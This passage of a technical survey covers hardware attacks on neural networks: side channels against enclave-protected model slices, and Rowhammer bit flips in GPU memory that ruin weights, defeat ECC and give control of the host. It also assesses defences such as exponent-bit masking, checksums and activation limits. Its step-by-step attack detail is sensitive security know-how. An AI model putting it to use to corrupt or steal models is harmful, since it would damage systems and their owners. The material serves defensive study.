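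These attacks targeted server processors with separate memory modules, so they don't show that a phone's enclave is equally exposed. But on-device designs have a similar gap. Li and colleagues assume that the enclave is secure and exclude side channels and physical attacks, even though their attacker owns the device and can take it apart.

TEESlice in particular leaves an attacker fewer weights to recover from the enclave, because all the private weights are in the slices and the attacker already has everything else. The attacker can use the public backbone to calculate what enters the first slice for any chosen input, and so could attack the slices one after another with correlation power analysis. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining TEESlice with existing side-channel defences but did not test such an attack. Masking the slices would leave the backbone's multiplications on the GPU unchanged,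 so it would add much less computation than masking the whole network.

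## Error correction and selective protection against bit flips in GPU memory

An enclave keeps a network's weights away from the owner of the machine, but most GPUs hold the weights in ordinary memory chips that several programs may share. Rowhammer, which DeepSteal used to read weights on a desktop computer, can also change them. Researchers first showed this on a separate graphics card in July 2025. By August 2026, researchers had caused errors that a GPU's error-correcting code (ECC) could not repair.

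### Why one exponent bit can ruin a weight

GPUs often store weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, with one sign bit s, five exponent bits that form a number e, and ten fraction bits that form a number f. The value is

(−1)ˢ · 2ᵉ⁻¹⁵ · (1 + f/1024).

For the weight 0.25, e is 13 and f is 0, so the stored bits are 0 01101 0000000000. The table shows the effect of flipping one of them.

| Bit that flips | New weight |
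|---|---|
| Sign | −0.25 |
| Highest exponent bit | 16,384 |
| Second exponent bit | 0.00098 |
| Third exponent bit | 0.0156 |
| Fourth exponent bit | 1 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.125 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.375 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.2502 |

Flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies this weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A neuron with an input of 3 then adds 49,152 to its sum instead of 0.75, which outweighs all the other products. Every weight between −2 and 2 has a 0 in this position, and nearly all weights in trained networks are in that range. If a weight in that range has a magnitude of 1 or more, the flip produces infinity or an invalid number.

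A bit flip cannot change an 8-bit integer weight by as much as it can change a floating-point one. With a scale of 0.05, the chip stores 0.25 as 5. Flipping the highest bit gives −123, or −6.15 after scaling, so the product changes by 19.2 instead of 49,151. This is consistent with the electromagnetic pulse experiments described earlier, which did far more damage to floating-point networks than to the largest 8-bit one. But the scale itself is usually a floating-point number, and a flip in its exponent would change every weight that uses it.

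Quantised networks are still vulnerable to an attacker who chooses the bits. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) used the network's gradients to find the bit in each layer whose flip should increase the error most. They tried these flips, kept the most damaging one, and repeated the search. Flipping 13 of the 93 million weight bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18 lowered its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, whereas 100 random flips lowered it by less than 1%. They flipped the bits in software, but a real attacker depends on which memory cells are weak.

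### GPUHammer: eight flips on one card

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) presented the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card. They tested four memory banks on each of three NVIDIA GPUs, for about 30 hours per bank. They found eight bit flips on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory, and none on an A100 or a laptop RTX 3080.

Eight bit flips were enough to sharply reduce the accuracy of five image classifiers because two of the flips lined up with the highest exponent bit of a 16-bit weight. Either of those two reduced the classifiers' average accuracy from 71% to about 0.1%. Two other flips hit fraction bits and changed no classifier's accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

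The attacker cannot choose which memory cell flips but can influence which weight is stored there. Lin and colleagues moved the victim's data by a random distance before each attempt. After eight attempts with one of the flips, the classifiers had lost more than 99% of their original accuracy on average. The same attack failed on 32-bit weights because none of the available flips lined up with their highest exponent bit.

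The experiment assumed that the attacker and the victim took turns on the same GPU, that the victim's software immediately reused memory the attacker had freed, and that error-correcting code (ECC) was off. ECC would have corrected all eight bit flips, because each was in a different memory row.

### From weights to page tables

Three more attacks, made public in April 2026, targeted page tables, which the GPU uses to translate a program's addresses into locations in memory. If an entry points to page 12, or 1100 in binary, one bit flip can change it to 1110. The program can then read and write page 14, which may belong to someone else. If page 14 contains page tables, the program can rewrite its own entries and gain access to all of the GPU's memory.

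From there, an attacker can try to reach the computer's main memory. The usual barrier is the IOMMU, a circuit that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can access. Two of the attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, took over the host computer only with the IOMMU off. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also did so with it on. The IOMMU has to let the GPU write to some of the GPU driver's data. By corrupting this data, the attacker could exploit bugs in the driver and gain root access, which means full control of the machine. The attack also stole cryptographic keys and language-model weights from GPU memory.

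The table compares the attacks on the A6000. The flip counts come from *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the attack that followed in August, and are all for memory with ECC off.

| Attack | Flips per memory bank | Main effect | IOMMU | ECC during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 2.0 | Ruined image classifiers | Irrelevant | Off |
| GeForge | 2.2 | Control of the host | Off | Off |
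| GPUBreach | 5.6 | Stolen keys and weights, control of the host | On | Off |
| GDDRHammer | 94.8 | Control of the host | Off | Off |
| GPUThor | 14,311 | Crashes, control of the host | Off or on, depending on the error | On |

Consumer cards can be vulnerable too. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) quotes a report that GeForge caused 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, compared with 202 on the workstation card.

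### What ECC corrects and what it only detects

A simple error-correcting code stores every bit four times, so a 1 becomes 1111 and a 0 becomes 0000.

| Flips in 1111 | Stored bits | What the decoder does |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1101 | Restores 1111 |
| Two | 1001 | Detects an error but cannot tell which value is right |
| Three | 0001 | "Corrects" the bits to 0000, which is wrong |

A SECDED ("single error correction, double error detection") code corrects one flipped bit in a memory word and detects two. Three flips can leave the word one flip away from a different valid pattern, in which case the decoder flips a fourth bit and treats the result as correct.

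Practical codes are far more compact. NVIDIA does not publish the code its GDDR6 cards use, but Lin and colleagues infer from the errors they caused that it adds one byte of check bits to every 16 bytes of data. With eight check bits, a code that corrects single errors can also detect all double errors in at most 120 data bits, and 16 bytes is 128 bits. If the inferred layout is right, some pairs of flips must look like single errors, and the decoder would miscorrect them as well. Lin and colleagues did not report such a case.

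ECC worked against the early attacks because two flips almost never fell into the same 16-byte block. A bank of the A6000 contains about 8.4 million blocks, so two randomly placed flips have about a 1 in 8.4 million chance of sharing one. But doubling the number of flips roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could share a block. If GPUThor's 14,311 flips per bank were placed at random, about 49 blocks across four banks would contain two flips, and the GPUThor tests found 53.

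### GPUThor with ECC switched on

GPUThor activates the rows next to its target more intensely than earlier attacks. With ECC off, it caused about 73,000 to 378,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards (the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000). Finding and exploiting a suitable flip on the A6000 took 1.1 minutes, compared with 21.9 hours using the GPUHammer method.

Across four banks on each card, 387 blocks had two bit flips and two blocks had three. These errors come from the tests with ECC off, although TecnoAndroid's article *GPUThor, l’attacco che aggira l’ECC delle GPU NVIDIA* attributes them to memory with ECC on. The researchers could switch ECC on only for the A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that did not offer the option. GPUThor has therefore defeated ECC on the A6000, but the results for the other cards only suggest that it would do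 so there.

On the A6000 with ECC on, the attack caused 94 detected but uncorrectable errors in four banks, or about one per hour. Each error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets the GPU. If a reset takes 0.3 hours, an attacker could keep the machine out of service nearly a quarter of the time. NVIDIA's cards also retire memory rows with such errors and replace them with spares. The A6000 ran out of spares in one bank within 18 hours and marked itself as eligible for replacement under NVIDIA's warranty policy.

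The GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop programs after it detects an error, so detection does not always prevent them from using the corrupted data. During that delay, the attacker's program can use a corrupted page table. Of the 94 errors, 26 were suitable for this. Taking over the host took less than a millisecond but required the IOMMU to be off.

Lin and colleagues found an error with three bit flips that the GPU counted as corrected, so nothing crashed and the attacker had plenty of time. They used this error to gain control of the host even with the IOMMU on. Preparing the attack took about four days. They found only one such error in four banks, so an attacker might have to search longer on another A6000.

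These exploits did not target weights directly, but an attacker who controls the host can read or change any weights the machine uses. GPUThor produced no flips on the tested cards with HBM (the stacked memory in data-centre GPUs such as the A100) or GDDR6X, or on newer cards with GDDR6. Those memories may have better defences, or the attack may simply have been designed for a different generation.

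### NVIDIA's advice and the cost of ECC

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised customers to switch on ECC. On the A6000, this slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and reduced usable memory by about 6%. The GPUBreach researchers found two cloud providers that rented out such cards with ECC off by default. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, some newer GPUs also have ECC inside the memory chips, and Hopper and Blackwell cards with this feature switch it on automatically.

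NVIDIA changed its advice in August 2026 in response to GPUThor. According to OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computers between research institutions, NVIDIA now recommends combining ECC with an active IOMMU, checking how users share GPUs, and monitoring for memory errors and unexpected resets. NVIDIA also recommends its data-centre products where security matters most. OSG adds that a driver update alone does not fully solve the problem. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* reports that no patch is coming and that the researchers plan to release their code on 15 November.

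According to OSG, NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. The results support this for the 26 detected errors but not for the one silent error. Monitoring can also miss silent errors, because the GPU does not retire a row after one. The GPU's counter of corrected errors also becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

### Guarding only the most sensitive bits

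Most of the danger comes from flips in the highest exponent bit of each 16-bit weight, so a developer could protect only that bit. If all the weights lie between −2 and 2, the bit is always 0, and the software can set it to 0 whenever it reads a weight. This needs no additional memory and would have stopped both of GPUHammer's damaging flips. But standard matrix libraries don't include this step, so the developer would have to add it and accept some loss of speed.

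An attacker who knows about this defence can target the other 15 bits, but as long as the highest exponent bit stays at 0, no combination of flips can move a weight outside the range from −2 to 2. The largest possible change to a weight is just under 4, compared with tens of thousands without the defence. Much as with a quantised network, the attacker then needs several well-chosen flips instead of one.

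GPUHammer's eight flips would rarely have given an attacker enough to choose from, but GPUThor offers many more. At the A6000's rate, the roughly 12 megabytes occupied by an 8-bit ResNet-18 would contain about 1,300 weak cells. That is only one in every 70,000 bits, so the attacker could not reproduce the 13 flips that Rakin, He and Fan selected. The attacker could still search the available cells for the most harmful combination, then move the weights and search again. Whether this would ruin the network depends on how many combinations do serious damage, which neither experiment measured.

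### Guarding only some layers

Protecting selected layers is a weaker defence for floating-point networks. In earlier simulations cited in the GPUHammer paper, almost half of a network's weights each had an exponent bit that could cause serious damage if it alone were flipped, so an attacker does not need to hit a particular layer.

Suppose a developer protects layers containing 90% of the weights, and the remaining weights are just as sensitive. An attacker who moves the data at random would then hit an unprotected weight in about one attempt out of ten. GPUHammer's eight attempts would become about 80, which would take 48 minutes at its rate of 50 attempts in half an hour. An attacker who knows which layers are unprotected can target them and avoid most of this delay.

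Choosing layers by sensitivity is more useful with 8-bit weights, because the harm from a flip varies more between bits and layers. But a ranking made on the unprotected network can mislead the designer, because the search by Rakin, He and Fan picks the most harmful flip at each step on the assumption that every layer can be attacked. After protecting the layers it picks, the designer has to run the search again on the rest and count how many flips the attack now needs. If that number rises only from 13 to 20, the protection has achieved little against GPUThor.

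### Checksums and limits on activations

Checksums can cover every weight with little extra storage. In *RADAR* (2021), Jingtao Li, Rakin and colleagues divide the weights of an 8-bit network into groups and calculate a two-bit signature for each group. The chip recalculates the signatures during inference and compares them with securely stored copies. If a signature doesn't match, the chip sets all the weights in that group to zero, which is fairly safe because most trained weights are already close to zero. On ResNet-18, the method detected an average of 9.6 out of ten bit flips chosen by an attacker and raised accuracy from below 1% to above 69%. In simulations, it added less than 1% to inference time.

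A simple sum misses changes that cancel out, such as one flip that lowers a weight by 128 and another that raises a weight in the same group by 128. RADAR forms its groups from weights scattered across a layer, which makes such pairs harder to find. An attacker who learned the grouping could look for two suitable weak cells, and GPUThor's higher flip rate makes finding them more likely. The developer could respond with longer signatures, which use more memory.

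Limiting activations reduces the effect of a bit flip without detecting it. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2021) tested a method called Ranger in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*. Ranger records the normal range of values in a network and restricts later values to that range. If a neuron's output normally stays below 6, a faulty value of 49,152 becomes 6. Ranger made eight networks 3 to 50 times as resilient to hardware errors without reducing their accuracy.

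Those tests used random errors, and an attacker can choose worse ones. A convolutional layer uses the same weight at every position in an image, so one flip could push an entire channel to its upper limit. Invalid numbers (NaNs) need a separate check, because a program that replaces only values greater than 6 will let them through. The comparison is always false for a NaN. Limits also don't catch errors that stay within the normal range, such as a flipped sign.

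### Attacks that leave the weights unchanged

All these selective defences assume that the attacker targets the weights. GPUBreach instead changed a single branch instruction in the code of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix multiplication library, in GPU memory. This lowered the accuracy of image classifiers from as much as 80% to 0%. A checksum over the weights would not have detected the change, and protecting more layers would not have helped, because they all use the same library. An attacker with access to all of the GPU's memory could also change the code that performs the checks.

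ECC for the whole memory covers code and page tables as well as weights, so it is more useful than guarding weights alone, even though GPUThor can sometimes defeat it. Separating customers also helps. The GPUHammer paper notes that NVIDIA's confidential mode gives a whole GPU to one customer and its Multi-Instance GPU feature gives each customer separate memory channels. The attack on the classifiers required the attacker's data to be in the same memory banks as another customer's weights, and both features prevent this.

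An attacker may also be able to write to memory without causing errors. In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium demonstrated an attack that altered a model's weights through server management hardware instead of Rowhammer. ECC does not detect a change made through an ordinary write, because the memory controller calculates new check bits for the altered data.
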